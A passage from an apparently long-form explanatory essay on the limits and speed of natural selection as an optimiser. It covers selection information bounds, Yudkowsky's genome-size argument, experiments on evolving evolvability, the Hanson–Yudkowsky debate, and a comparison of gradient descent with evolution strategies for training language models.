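where N is the population size and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents. N enters because the next generation comes from N separate draws of a parent, or 2N with two parents, and selection can bias every draw by C bits.

The strength of selection determines how close a population comes to the limit. Take a population of 100 in which one individual has a new, beneficial version of a gene. With drift alone, the new version would have a 1% chance of taking over. If selection is so strong that only its carrier can breed, the new version is certain to take over, a gain of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so the population gains one bit per unit of cost. Under very weak selection, the new version's chances improve only slightly, but the population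 can gain up to N bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size (here 100). Hledík and colleagues say Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because they left chance out of their models.

Each weakly selected gene contributes very little, so large gains require many of them. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and a cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, which makes it less efficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier adaptation.

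### Selection that shapes the path

The same mathematics separates selection that changes where a population ends up from selection that changes only how it gets there:

total selection = information gained + effect on the path.

Total selection is how far selection shifts each generation's outcomes from what drift and mutation alone would have produced, added up over all generations. The effect on the path is how much the path differs from those drift would have followed to the same end.

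In the population of 100 where only one individual breeds, total selection is 100 × 6.6, or about 660 bits, and the information gained is 6.6 bits. The other 99% of the selection made the new version take over in a single generation, when drift would have taken far longer. Hledík and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in their simulations. Fairly strong selection made a beneficial version spread much faster than drift would, and information rose quickly, but some of it was lost by the time the version had taken over or died out.

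This makes the difference between speed and net progress precise. If the peppered moths return to exactly the mixture of colours they had before the soot, the information gained about colour is zero, and all the selection on their wings in the meantime counts as an effect on the path. The same applies to finch beaks that grow in one drought and shrink back in the next.

Populations also need selection to keep the information they have gained, because mutation constantly erodes it. Hledík and colleagues simulated a sexual population of 40 with 1,000 genes, where the beneficial version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained about 0.09 bits per gene, or 88 bits in total, at a selection cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. That is about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, whereas very strong selection at the same mutation rate would maintain only about 1,400. Populations without recombination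 maintained less information for the same cost.

A similar trade-off limits animal and plant breeders. If they select too strongly, they get a larger improvement in the next generation but a smaller one in the long run, because they lose the genetic diversity that later improvements need.

### The 25-megabyte genome

Yudkowsky's 2007 post applied the one-bit limit to keeping a genome intact. In mammals, copying errors change about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. To keep a genome stable, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they appear, and he argued that removing each one takes about one death, however mild the mutation is. A mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. If selection in mammals can supply about one bit per generation, it can protect about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per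 base. Nearly all of the 3 billion bases in the human genome would then have to be junk.

He checked this by writing a program in which each pair of parents had four children and the better half of the population survived. By his argument, selection could maintain 10 bits with a mutation probability of 0.1, but in the program it maintained about 20.

Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried mutation probabilities from 0.03 to 0.14, with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites. The number of good sites was proportional to 1/*m*², where *m* is the mutation probability, whereas the argument required 1/*m*. At a mutation probability of 0.005, about 947 of the 1,000 sites stayed good. When another reader removed sex from the program, the number of good sites was proportional to 1/*m* again, and the population maintained only about a third as much information.

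The mistake, according to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, is overlooking that one death can remove many harmful mutations, even if each mutation eventually causes one death. This happens because individuals with more harmful mutations are more likely to die. If the average individual has 100 of them, the standard deviation is about 10, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 8. In general, selection can remove about √G mutations per genome in each generation, where G is the number of useful sites, while copying errors add G × *m*, where *m* is the error rate per site. The two balance when G is about 1/*m*². With an error rate of one in 100 million, G could be 10 million billion, far more than the human genome contains.

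Yudkowsky added a warning to the post saying that his calculation had failed. He still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, and that the older arguments for some limit were sound. Hledík and colleagues show that one bit per generation isn't a general limit either, which undermines more of the argument than he gave up. But Dai's result is also optimistic, because it assumes that selection removes exactly the worst half of the population, whereas in nature many deaths are due to bad luck.

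The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that the 25-megabyte limit could be tested, since it implies that no organism has more functional DNA than that. Humans appear to have roughly twice as much. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, report that in at least 7% of the human genome, or about 49 megabytes, small changes typically reduce fitness. Most of the genome could still be junk, but the calculation behind the limit does not show that it must be.

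### Limits from variation in fitness

Researchers have also derived limits on how fast the average of a trait can change. These follow from Price's equation, in which selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so for selection within one generation,

change in average ≤ SD of trait × SD of relative fitness.

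In the 1977 drought on Daphne Major, about 15% of the medium ground finches survived. The survivors had a relative fitness of 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, and the others had zero, so the standard deviation of relative fitness was about 2.4. The standard deviation of beak depth was 0.9 mm. Selection could have raised average beak depth by at most the product of these two standard deviations, about 2.1 mm. The average among survivors rose by 0.54 mm, about a quarter of the maximum, because survival depended only partly on beak depth.

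Luis Pedro García-Pintos derived limits of this kind in *Limits on the Evolutionary Rates of Biological Traits* for populations that also undergo mutation and drift. Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2023), in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*, separate the contributions of selection and mutation. They measure a trait's speed in standard deviations per unit of time and show that

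speed due to selection − M ≤ total speed ≤ speed due to selection + M.

M is the greatest speed that mutation alone could produce. If selection moves a trait by 0.30 standard deviations and M is 0.02, the total change must be between 0.28 and 0.32. The older limit, based only on variation in fitness, might allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

The new limit is more informative when selection is much stronger than mutation. Hoshino and colleagues ran simulations in which the highest growth rates were 100 times the highest mutation rates, and found that the limit was more informative mainly early on, when the population was far from equilibrium. They assume a constant environment and suggest testing the limit by filming individual bacteria as they grow and divide.

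*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) describes variation in fitness as a resource that allows rapid evolution, within physical limits on energy and information. But these limits apply to the speed of evolution in either direction, whether or not the change lasts.

### Peaks that are too far away or too close

The shape of a fitness landscape can make improvements hard to find, even for a population with plenty of time and variation. In a simple case, a genotype has three sites, each 0 or 1. Genotype 000 has a fitness of 1, and 001, 011, 111 and 110 have fitnesses of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other three genotypes have a fitness of 0. The only peak, 110, differs from 000 at two sites, but a population that starts at 000 and climbs one mutation at a time needs four steps, because it has to change the third site and later change it back.

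With more sites, such detours can become extremely long. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied the NK model, a standard family of landscapes in which the effect of each gene depends on K others. When K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so the number of steps multiplies each time the genome grows by a fixed amount. If the number doubled with every added gene, climbing a landscape with 100 genes would require more steps than any population could take.

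Kaznatcheev also shows that finding a local peak on these landscapes is as hard as any problem in a large class that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. If they are right, no evolutionary process could quickly reach a local peak on all such landscapes, even one that sometimes moved downhill. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes later work by him and others on landscapes with a single peak. On some of these, a population that always takes the best available step keeps improving and never gets stuck on a poor peak, but it needs an impractical number of steps to reach the top.

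*Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) links such landscapes to open-ended evolution, in which a population keeps evolving indefinitely in an unchanging environment. This might partly explain why Lenski's bacteria kept improving for so long, but a large supply of small improvements could have the same effect. The results describe worst cases, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* calls the question underexplored.

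Peck and Waxman describe the opposite problem, where evolution stops almost immediately. They consider a bacterium with 5 million DNA sites and a random starting genome. If the sites don't interact, about three quarters of them start with the wrong base, and selection eventually corrects all 3.75 million. If every site affects every other, the number of beneficial mutations before the population reaches a local peak is only about

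ln(3L − 1),

where L is the number of sites. For 5 million sites this is about 17. One site in roughly 300,000 has changed, and the rest of the genome is as random as it was at the start.

Any further single mutation would now be harmful, so selection protects every site. A biologist who counted protected sites, at two bits each, would conclude that selection had put 10 million bits of information into the genome. But in a landscape this random, about one genotype in 15 million is a local peak, and merely reaching one of them is worth only about 24 bits. Counting protected sites can therefore greatly overstate what selection has achieved, and this includes the 49 megabytes in the human genome. (That figure still counts against Yudkowsky's limit, which concerned how many bases selection could protect.)

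Peck and Waxman propose a measure called reproductive information. It is how much our uncertainty about an organism falls when we know the fitness of every possible type in its environment and take natural selection into account. We can also learn about an environment from the organisms in it. Dry surroundings make a cactus more likely, so finding a cactus suggests that its surroundings are dry. The measure also works with visible traits, which should make it easier to use, since nobody can list the fitness of every possible genotype. It could also apply to groups of organisms, such as insect colonies, if selection acts on whole groups.

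## Can evolution speed up its own search?

How fast a population can improve depends partly on how it reproduces. In MacKay's model, sexual populations improved much faster than asexual ones. Sex itself evolved, so evolution has changed the way it finds improvements at least once. Biologists can now watch smaller changes of this kind in the laboratory, but it is much harder to tell how much such changes shaped the history of life.

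### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky calls the things being optimised the object level and the structure of the optimising process the meta level. Cats are on the object level, while the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. A mutation that sharpens a cat's hearing changes the cat but not the cycle. The Read the Sequences essay therefore describes the meta level as protected, with sex, cells and DNA as rare exceptions. Sex, for example, added mating and recombination to the cycle.

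In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky divides optimisation velocity, the speed at which a process finds improvements, into three parts. Slope is how good the nearby options are and how easy they are to find. Resources are what the process can use to search, such as the number of individuals in a population. Efficiency is how much searching the process does with those resources, which depends on its structure.

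In Lenski's *E. coli* experiment, the slope depends on which beneficial mutations are available, and the resources are the cells in each flask. Efficiency depends on things like the mutation rate and whether the bacteria exchange genes. Fitness gains shrank mainly because the slope fell.

An object-level change can also affect the search. If a mutation helps animals get more food from the same land, the population may grow and find later improvements sooner. Yudkowsky guesses that search speed rises with the logarithm of population size until the population is trying every nearby mutation. He says he is "eyeballing" this rather than doing the mathematics, and he assumes that the benefits of mutations follow an exponential distribution, with larger benefits progressively rarer.

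A simple calculation supports his guess. On average, the best of ten mutations drawn from such a distribution is 2.9 times as beneficial as a typical one, the best of 100 is 5.2 times, and the best of 1,000 is 7.5 times. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about the same amount. The guess works less well for populations so small that useful mutations rarely appear, because doubling the population would roughly halve the time until the next one.

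### Cells, DNA, sex and animals

Yudkowsky applies this scheme to several large steps in the history of life, including the cell. A cell's boundary allows a division of labour and keeps genes together with the chemicals they help to make, so genes that do useful work benefit from it. He treats cells mostly as an improvement in slope, and considers it a matter of taste whether they also changed the meta level. One reader suggested that cells might have spread simply because chemical reactions run faster in a small volume of water. Yudkowsky agreed that the immediate advantage was probably that a cell limits diffusion, and that better evolution was an accidental result.

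DNA separated the storage of information from chemical work, which opened up many new possibilities. It also made copying more accurate, so a genome could hold more information before errors destroyed it. Yudkowsky counted the improvement in accuracy as a direct change to the meta level. He wondered whether opening up so many possibilities should count as one too, and admitted that his distinctions were starting to break down. He expected DNA to have come after cells, but said he hadn't looked up the standard theory.

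Sex is his clearest example of a meta-level change. In many-celled animals, by contrast, cells with identical genes came to specialise in different tasks, which made a huge range of new bodies possible without much changing how selection works.

He dismissed the arrival of complex single cells as unimportant. A reader replied that mitochondria, which supply such cells with energy, had allowed much larger genomes and so a wider search. The scheme helps identify what each step changed, but it does not provide an agreed list of meta-level changes to count.

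### Benefits that come too late

A genetic change that speeds up evolution has to spread before the faster evolution has brought any benefit. Yudkowsky argues that such a change must also help its carriers within, say, the next two generations, or it will disappear. He thinks this is why such changes are rare, even though a biologist could easily think of several useful ones.

Sexual reproduction shows how serious the problem is. Suppose every female in a species has four young. A female that clones herself has four daughters, while one that reproduces sexually has two daughters and two sons. If males don't help raise the young, the ratio of cloning females to sexual females doubles every generation and rises 1,024-fold in ten generations. If the benefits of faster adaptation take a thousand generations to arrive, the sexual females may die out first.

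*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* demonstrates the same problem with mutation rates in Avida, a computer platform where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Populations evolved for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation. From about generation 230 onwards, a rate of 4.6 gave the highest fitness. Before generation 50, the lowest rate did, presumably because most mutations do harm and the benefits of the rare good ones take time to build up. Natural selection failed to find the rate that was best in the long run.

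Evolvability can still increase if the traits that raise it also bring an earlier benefit. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment that first put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour. The strong selection produced proteins that folded more reliably, so they tolerated more mutations and evolved the new colour sooner. Nothing in the first stage had favoured the new colour, so the advantage came from a larger supply of usable variation.

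Recombination might also have a quick benefit, because parasites often adapt to the particular hosts they live in. A cloned offspring has the same defences as its mother, so her parasites are already adapted to it, while a sexually produced offspring has a new combination of genes. A reader of *Life's Story Continues* used this argument to suggest that the long-term benefits of faster evolution are often short-term benefits on a larger scale. Yudkowsky called the parasite hypothesis plausible but didn't think it made the puzzle of sex simple. In the example with four young, the sexually produced ones would have to be twice as likely to survive for sex to do as well as cloning, so parasites would have to do a lot of damage.

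There is better evidence that sex, once it exists, speeds up adaptation. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) cites laboratory work in which *E. coli* engineered for constant recombination and higher mutation rates adapted faster than control populations. This supports MacKay's general point but does not explain how sex first spread.

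### Mutation rates in Lenski's bacteria

A single mutation can greatly increase the mutation rate by disabling one of the stages in which cells correct DNA copying errors. According to lecture slides by Sniegowski (2017), the basic copying process makes about one error in 100,000 DNA letters. Proofreading reduces this to one in 10 million, and later repair to one in a billion. Losing that later repair can therefore raise the rate about a hundredfold.

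Cells with such a mutation are called mutators. They produce more harmful mutations as well as more beneficial ones, but in an asexual population a mutator gene stays in the same genome as any beneficial mutation it causes. Suppose one cell in 1,000 is a mutator with 100 times the normal mutation rate. Mutators then produce about 9% of all new beneficial mutations. If one of these mutations takes over the population, the mutator gene takes over with it, even though the gene may be slightly harmful in itself. Biologists call this hitchhiking. It is much less effective in sexual populations, where recombination soon separates the mutator gene from the beneficial mutation.

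Six of Lenski's twelve populations evolved very high mutation rates. In the data Maddamsetti and Grant analysed, the main DNA repair defects appeared between about generation 2,000 and generation 35,000. They think the mutator genes probably spread by hitchhiking. These bacteria had more variation of every kind, but nothing made that variation better matched to past environments.

According to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, the mutator populations have tended to adapt faster than the others. But *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* finds that higher mutation rates generally did not make adaptation faster, although the genomes changed more quickly. Many of those changes may have spread only because they were in the same genomes as a few useful mutations.

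*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* helps explain the mixed results. The experimenters grew populations with different mutation rates for 3,000 generations, then tested them in more than 90 unfamiliar chemical environments. Modestly higher rates led to faster adaptation and better growth in some of the new environments. At the highest rates, some populations adapted less well and did poorly in the new environments, and their mutation rates then fell sharply.

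Mutation rates later fell in Lenski's experiment too, where Maddamsetti and Grant found clear declines in three of the six mutator populations. In one of these, the high rate had begun when a repair gene gained an extra copy of a six-letter DNA sequence that normally appears three times in a row. A version with the normal three copies took over at about generation 42,000, and the mutation rate returned to roughly its original level.

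In another population, the mutation rate declined only partially. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues estimated in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (2012) that one mutation had raised the rate about 150-fold, and that later mutations in a different repair gene cut it by 40 to 60%. They concluded that lower rates became advantageous as the scope for further adaptation shrank.

The experiment's website, The LTEE, explains why a partial reduction in mutation rate can be better than a complete one. If a mutator has 100 times the original mutation rate, halving its rate halves the harm from mutations, but the bacteria still produce 50 times as many beneficial mutations as they would at the original rate. In Yudkowsky's terms, the mutators had gained efficiency, but that efficiency became less valuable as the slope fell.

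### Selection among bacterial lineages

Lineages that adapt slowly may die out and leave room for those that adapt faster. *Parallel and Divergent Evolutionary Solutions* describes earlier work on *E. coli* in which one lineage eventually displaced another. When the researchers took clones from both lineages at the same point in time, the clone from the eventual winner repeatedly adapted faster. This result alone does not show that competition between lineages can build up evolvability over many rounds. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that natural selection had acted on evolvability itself.

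*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a three-year experiment that tested whether evolution can speed up its own search, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form of the bacterium makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid it lives in, where there is more oxygen. Once a mat forms, mutants that don't make cellulose can invade it. As these mutants use up the oxygen below, conditions favour cellulose-makers again.

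Barnett and colleagues required lineages to keep switching between the two forms by mutation. A lineage had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose, and that mutant's descendants then had three days to produce a cellulose-maker. Each stage started from a single cell type, so the bacteria had to evolve the other form afresh. If a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded. There were four groups of eight lineages.

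One group died out after failing at the 48th switch. In two others, mutators took over, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times the original across the whole genome. These groups gained more variation of every kind, as Lenski's mutators had.

The bacteria in the remaining group evolved to rely on a gene that turns cellulose production off when working and leaves it on when broken. The gene has a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start. Cells read a gene's letters in threes, so an extra copy of this sequence changes how all the later letters are grouped and breaks the gene. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does having three extra copies, because 21 letters divide evenly into threes.

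When a cell copies repeated DNA, it often slips and adds or drops a repeat, so each added copy made further switches more likely. With five extra copies, this kind of mutation was more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor, although the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome had not risen. Once lineages began to use this switch, their variation better matched the two conditions they repeatedly faced, and the share that died at each stage fell from 26% to 10%.

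The bacteria reached this point without any mutation having to spread solely because of its future benefits. Some early mutations weakened the gene, which turned cellulose on. Later ones compensated by making the cells read the gene more often, which turned cellulose off. By the end of this series, the cells were reading the gene about 30 times as much as their ancestors had. DNA that cells read often tends to mutate more, which made the first extra copy more likely. Each mutation had helped the bacteria in the conditions at the time, but lineages also differed in how easily they could switch next time. Cells that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had reached the same form through other mutations.

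Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder. They started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, reduced the population size by a factor of 30, and allowed only one day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the next stage. Those that had added copies survived. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had an average of eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

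The switch also had an unexpected benefit. When bacteria moved from the cellulose-making form to the other by changing the number of repeats, 21% of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6% when they switched through other mutations. Some of the additional mutations raised fitness. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switch early have more time to adapt to other features of their surroundings.

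The review *Synthetic Approaches* says this experiment proves that evolvability can evolve and is more than a by-product. That is fair for these conditions, but Barnett and colleagues call their set-up contrived. Only one of the four groups evolved the specific switch, and all four would have died out early if the experimenters had not replaced failed lineages. Bacteria that cause disease may face similar conditions in nature, because a few cells start each new infection and immune systems present the same challenges repeatedly. Many of these bacteria have genes with similar repeats.

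### Digital organisms in changing environments

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) used Avida to separate the two kinds of gain. Its digital organisms had genomes of 100 instructions and could earn more computing time, and so reproduce faster, by performing simple logical tasks. Each of two environments rewarded some tasks and penalised those that the other rewarded. Populations of up to 22,500 organisms evolved for about 30,000 generations. Some populations lived in a constant environment, while others switched between the two every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. For a further group, the rewards changed at random about every 30 generations.

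In the first experiments, Kumawat and colleagues kept the mutation rate fixed. At the end, they took the most common genotype from each population, made every version of it with one or two mutations (more than three million per genotype), and counted how many were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

| Environment | Median number of versions adapted to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 or 1 |
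| Random changes | 16 |
| Switch every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switch every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

The mutation rate was the same in every case, so the gain came from variation that better matched past environments. This variation also made adaptation faster. After the environment switched, lineages that had evolved with a change every 30 generations typically became perfectly adapted again in about 0.3 generations, compared with about two for lineages that had evolved with a change every 300 generations. The successful lineages had settled near boundaries between the two forms, where a small mutation could turn one into the other, so their advantage did not depend on sensing the change.

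Kumawat and colleagues then let the mutation rate evolve as well. The rate started at 0.001 per instruction copied. It fell to about 0.000007 in one of the constant environments but stayed at about 0.0009 when the environment switched every 30 generations. Switching mostly kept the rate from falling here, but when populations started at 0.0001 instead, the rate nearly doubled under the same switching.

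To see which kind of gain helped in unfamiliar conditions, they moved the evolved organisms into an environment with 127 new tasks. Organisms from the fixed-rate experiments did about equally well there, whatever their history, so having the right mutations for old environments did not help. Where mutation rates had evolved, organisms whose environment had switched every 30 generations acquired about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor and 18 for organisms whose environment had switched every three generations. Giving organisms from the fixed-rate experiments the evolved mutation rates reproduced these differences.

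More variation therefore helped with new problems, and better-matched variation helped with old ones. The second result depends on the past being a good guide to the future, so random changes in the environment did not produce it. Kumawat and colleagues also note that their organisms did not reproduce sexually, could not sense their surroundings, and could not do well in both environments at once. An animal that can adjust its body or behaviour to current conditions may have less need for useful mutations.

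### Hanson's objection

These experiments show that populations can become better at evolving, but not how much such changes mattered in the history of life. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this. The Read the Sequences essay had claimed that when something like sex changes the meta level, a new epoch begins and "everything proceeds faster from there". In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, Hanson (2008) read this as a claim about when growth had sped up and compared it with the record.

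On Hanson's reading, the largest increases in growth should have come with new optimisation processes, such as natural selection and human culture. Smaller ones should have come with meta-level changes such as cells, sex, writing and science, and the smallest with ordinary innovations. He listed five dramatic events from the fossil record:

| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
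| Bacteria-like cells in filaments | 3.5 |
| Complex single cells | 1.8 |
| Complex cells with sex | 1.1 |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 |

Perhaps two of these five, cells and sex, were meta-level changes in Yudkowsky's sense. Hanson acknowledged that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, but he thought it gave the ranking little support.

Hanson considered recent history a clearer test. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each seemed to have raised growth rates by a similar amount, whereas Yudkowsky's account appeared to give the arrival of humans much more weight. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Hanson thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. He suspected that industry depended less on scientific thinking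 than on networks of specialists, which required a large and dense economy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to predict growth rates. In *Observing Optimization*, he describes a new type of wolf that uses 10% more energy to become 20% better at hunting. It can displace the old type, but the same prey may then support fewer wolves. Anyone who measured progress by the number of wolves would see a decline, even though selection had produced a better hunter. He treats farming similarly. It did not improve human brains, but it greatly increased the number of people who could look for improvements, and food surpluses later supported specialists.

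*Life's Story Continues* argues that meta-level changes are so rare that most of the historical record should reflect changes in slope. Some object-level innovations have enormous effects because they make many others possible. It also argues that the meta level changed little between the first sexual animals and humans, although brains became much more sophisticated.

He also argues that progress can accelerate without any meta-level change. Suppose one gene in every 100 gives rise to a useful new gene each million years. A genome with 1,000 genes would gain 10 in the first million years, while one with 10,000 genes would gain 100. The number of genes would double about every 70 million years, even though the process that produces them stays the same.

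Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause an acceleration if such changes did not coincide with past accelerations. He also doubted that anyone could be very confident in abstractions that did not connect to historical data. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on how precise a prediction one wants from them. Hanson did agree with Yudkowsky that meta-level innovations may well be larger than average, as long as other factors were recognised too, such as how many new possibilities an innovation opens up.

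Yudkowsky is right that population size and economic growth are poor measures of how fast selection finds improvements. But his reply weakens the historical evidence for his own view. If meta-level changes are rare, there are few cases to compare. And if progress can accelerate without them, an acceleration in the record is not evidence of a meta-level change.

He suggested a better measure, which is how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Fossils rarely allow this measurement, but Kumawat and colleagues made a similar one by timing how quickly their digital lineages adapted to each switch. Lineages used to frequent switches adapted about six times as fast as those used to rare ones, but only in environments their ancestors had already encountered.

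## Do designed search methods have more direction than natural selection?

In the switching experiments, bacteria and digital organisms became more likely to produce useful mutations, but only for conditions their ancestors had already met. Engineers who train a neural network can calculate which small change would help most at the moment and make it, rather than wait for a useful mutation. This gives their method a far stronger local direction than natural selection has. It is less clear how much of that direction turns into progress, because methods that move almost at random have recently performed as well on some large language models.

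### One step of each

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training requires a loss, which is a score for how badly the network does on some examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, against their slopes:

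new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient, works backwards through the network from the loss. It finds every slope with roughly as much computation as two extra runs of the network.

One round of mutation and selection is much cruder. It copies the network, adds a random amount to every parameter, runs both versions and keeps the better one. The result shows whether the changes helped overall, but not which ones helped.

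Suppose the network has 10,000 parameters, and each random change comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The whole mutation has a length of about √10,000, or 100. Its component along the best direction comes from the same bell curve, so the average size of that component is only about 0.8, or 0.8% of the mutation's length. Half of all mutations point the wrong way, and selection discards them. A gradient step lies wholly along the best direction, so a small one improves the network about 125 times as much as a typical successful mutation of the same length. With a billion parameters, the ratio would be about 40,000.

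The "best direction" is only the steepest one for the next small step. Suppose the loss is x² + 100y², which is lowest at x = 0, y = 0. From x = 10, y = 1, the lowest point is mostly in the x direction, but the slope is ten times steeper along y. Only about a fifth of a gradient step's length is therefore along the straight line to the lowest point. Gradient descent can also stop at a point where no small step lowers the loss, just as a population can stop at a local fitness peak.

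### What narrows the gap

Engineers usually calculate the gradient from a small batch of examples, which makes it noisy. If the random part of a step is as long as the useful part and at right angles to it, the step's progress in the best direction is 0.71 of its length. If the random part is ten times as long, the fraction falls to 0.10. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), noise eventually overwhelms the signal when a language model learns from ordinary text, and the parameters wander. Reducing the step size then lets the loss fall suddenly.

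Selection can improve its direction by using more mutants, but the gain depends on how it uses them. One option is to keep only the best mutant. Another is to combine all the mutants into one step, giving positive weight to those that scored above average and negative weight to those below. For 10,000 parameters on an even slope with exact scores, the share of the step along the best direction is:

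| Mutants | Keep the best one | Combine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.049 | 0.995 |

Combining mutants works better because each one carries a little information about the slope, while their irrelevant changes tend to cancel out. Methods that do this belong to a family called evolution strategies.

Recombination gives sexual populations some of the benefit of following a gradient. In Lande's equation, if every trait has the same genetic variance and no genes affect two traits, a large population's average traits move in the direction that increases fitness fastest, as a gradient step would. But the population needs thousands or millions of lives to find that direction, while backpropagation needs a few runs of a program.

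Recombination also helps a population keep information despite copying errors, as the rewritten versions of Yudkowsky's program showed. Watkins finds in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* that very long genomes can hold the most information, even though each site is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. He suggests that genetic algorithms, programs that imitate mutation and selection, could also hold the most information when mutation keeps the population from settling on one genotype.

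Structured mutations can also help. If only 100 of the 10,000 parameters matter for a task, confining mutations to those 100 raises the fraction of a mutation's length that lies along the best direction from about 0.008 to about 0.08. The bacteria that evolved a repeated DNA sequence gained a similar advantage, because their mutations became concentrated in the gene that mattered.

### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

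Random mutations can improve large language models, though until recently most researchers assumed they couldn't. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 mutants per step. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 31% of the problems before training and 67% afterwards. The best result from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, was 55%.

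*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) makes a closer comparison between evolution strategies and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. After 100 steps, evolution strategies had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's Countdown score from 20.5% to 75.1%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. Evolution strategies did better than GRPO in mathematics and worse in chemistry. After 300 steps, they were ahead on all four tasks.

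The two methods had taken very different routes. Evolution strategies changed the parameters about 100 times as much, and in an almost unrelated direction. Most of the movement was a random walk, whose expected length is

distance = α × √(T × d ÷ N),

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of parameters and N the number of mutants. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, this gives about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. Quadrupling the steps doubled the distance, as it does for any random walker. GRPO had moved 1.0 and 1.8.

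A model can move this far at random because most directions hardly affect its performance, much as many mutations hardly affect an organism's fitness. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one.

Dailey and colleagues also found that partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 mutants typically did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Suppose a mutation lowers the score by 10 points on average because it moves the model so far, and its direction adds or subtracts about 1 point. Every mutant is then worse than its parent, but the least bad ones still show which directions help. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the combined step is about 11 times shorter than a single mutation. The loss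 from moving shrinks with the square of the distance, to about 0.08 points, while the step gains about 0.5 points from its better direction.

When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller mutations, some mutants beat their parent, but training was slower because the roughness of the scores hid the differences between mutants. They also tried applying a shortened version of the single best mutation, which worked, but less well than combining all 30.

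Natural selection can't make this kind of step. Offspring inherit gene versions whole, so recombination can shuffle harmful mutations into new combinations but can't shrink each one to a fraction of its size. If every mutant is worse than its parent, the best selection can do is keep the parent. An evolution strategy is therefore better thought of as a rough way to estimate the gradient than as a copy of evolution.

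More computing power makes the estimate less rough. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) build each mutation from two thin tables of numbers instead of one large one. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training about 100 times faster for large populations, and they used up to 1,048,576 mutants per step to train a small language model from scratch. That model scored slightly better than a more conventional one trained with backpropagation, but the comparison is loose because the two models had different designs and the conventional one was trained with a basic form of gradient descent.

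### How much each attempt can teach

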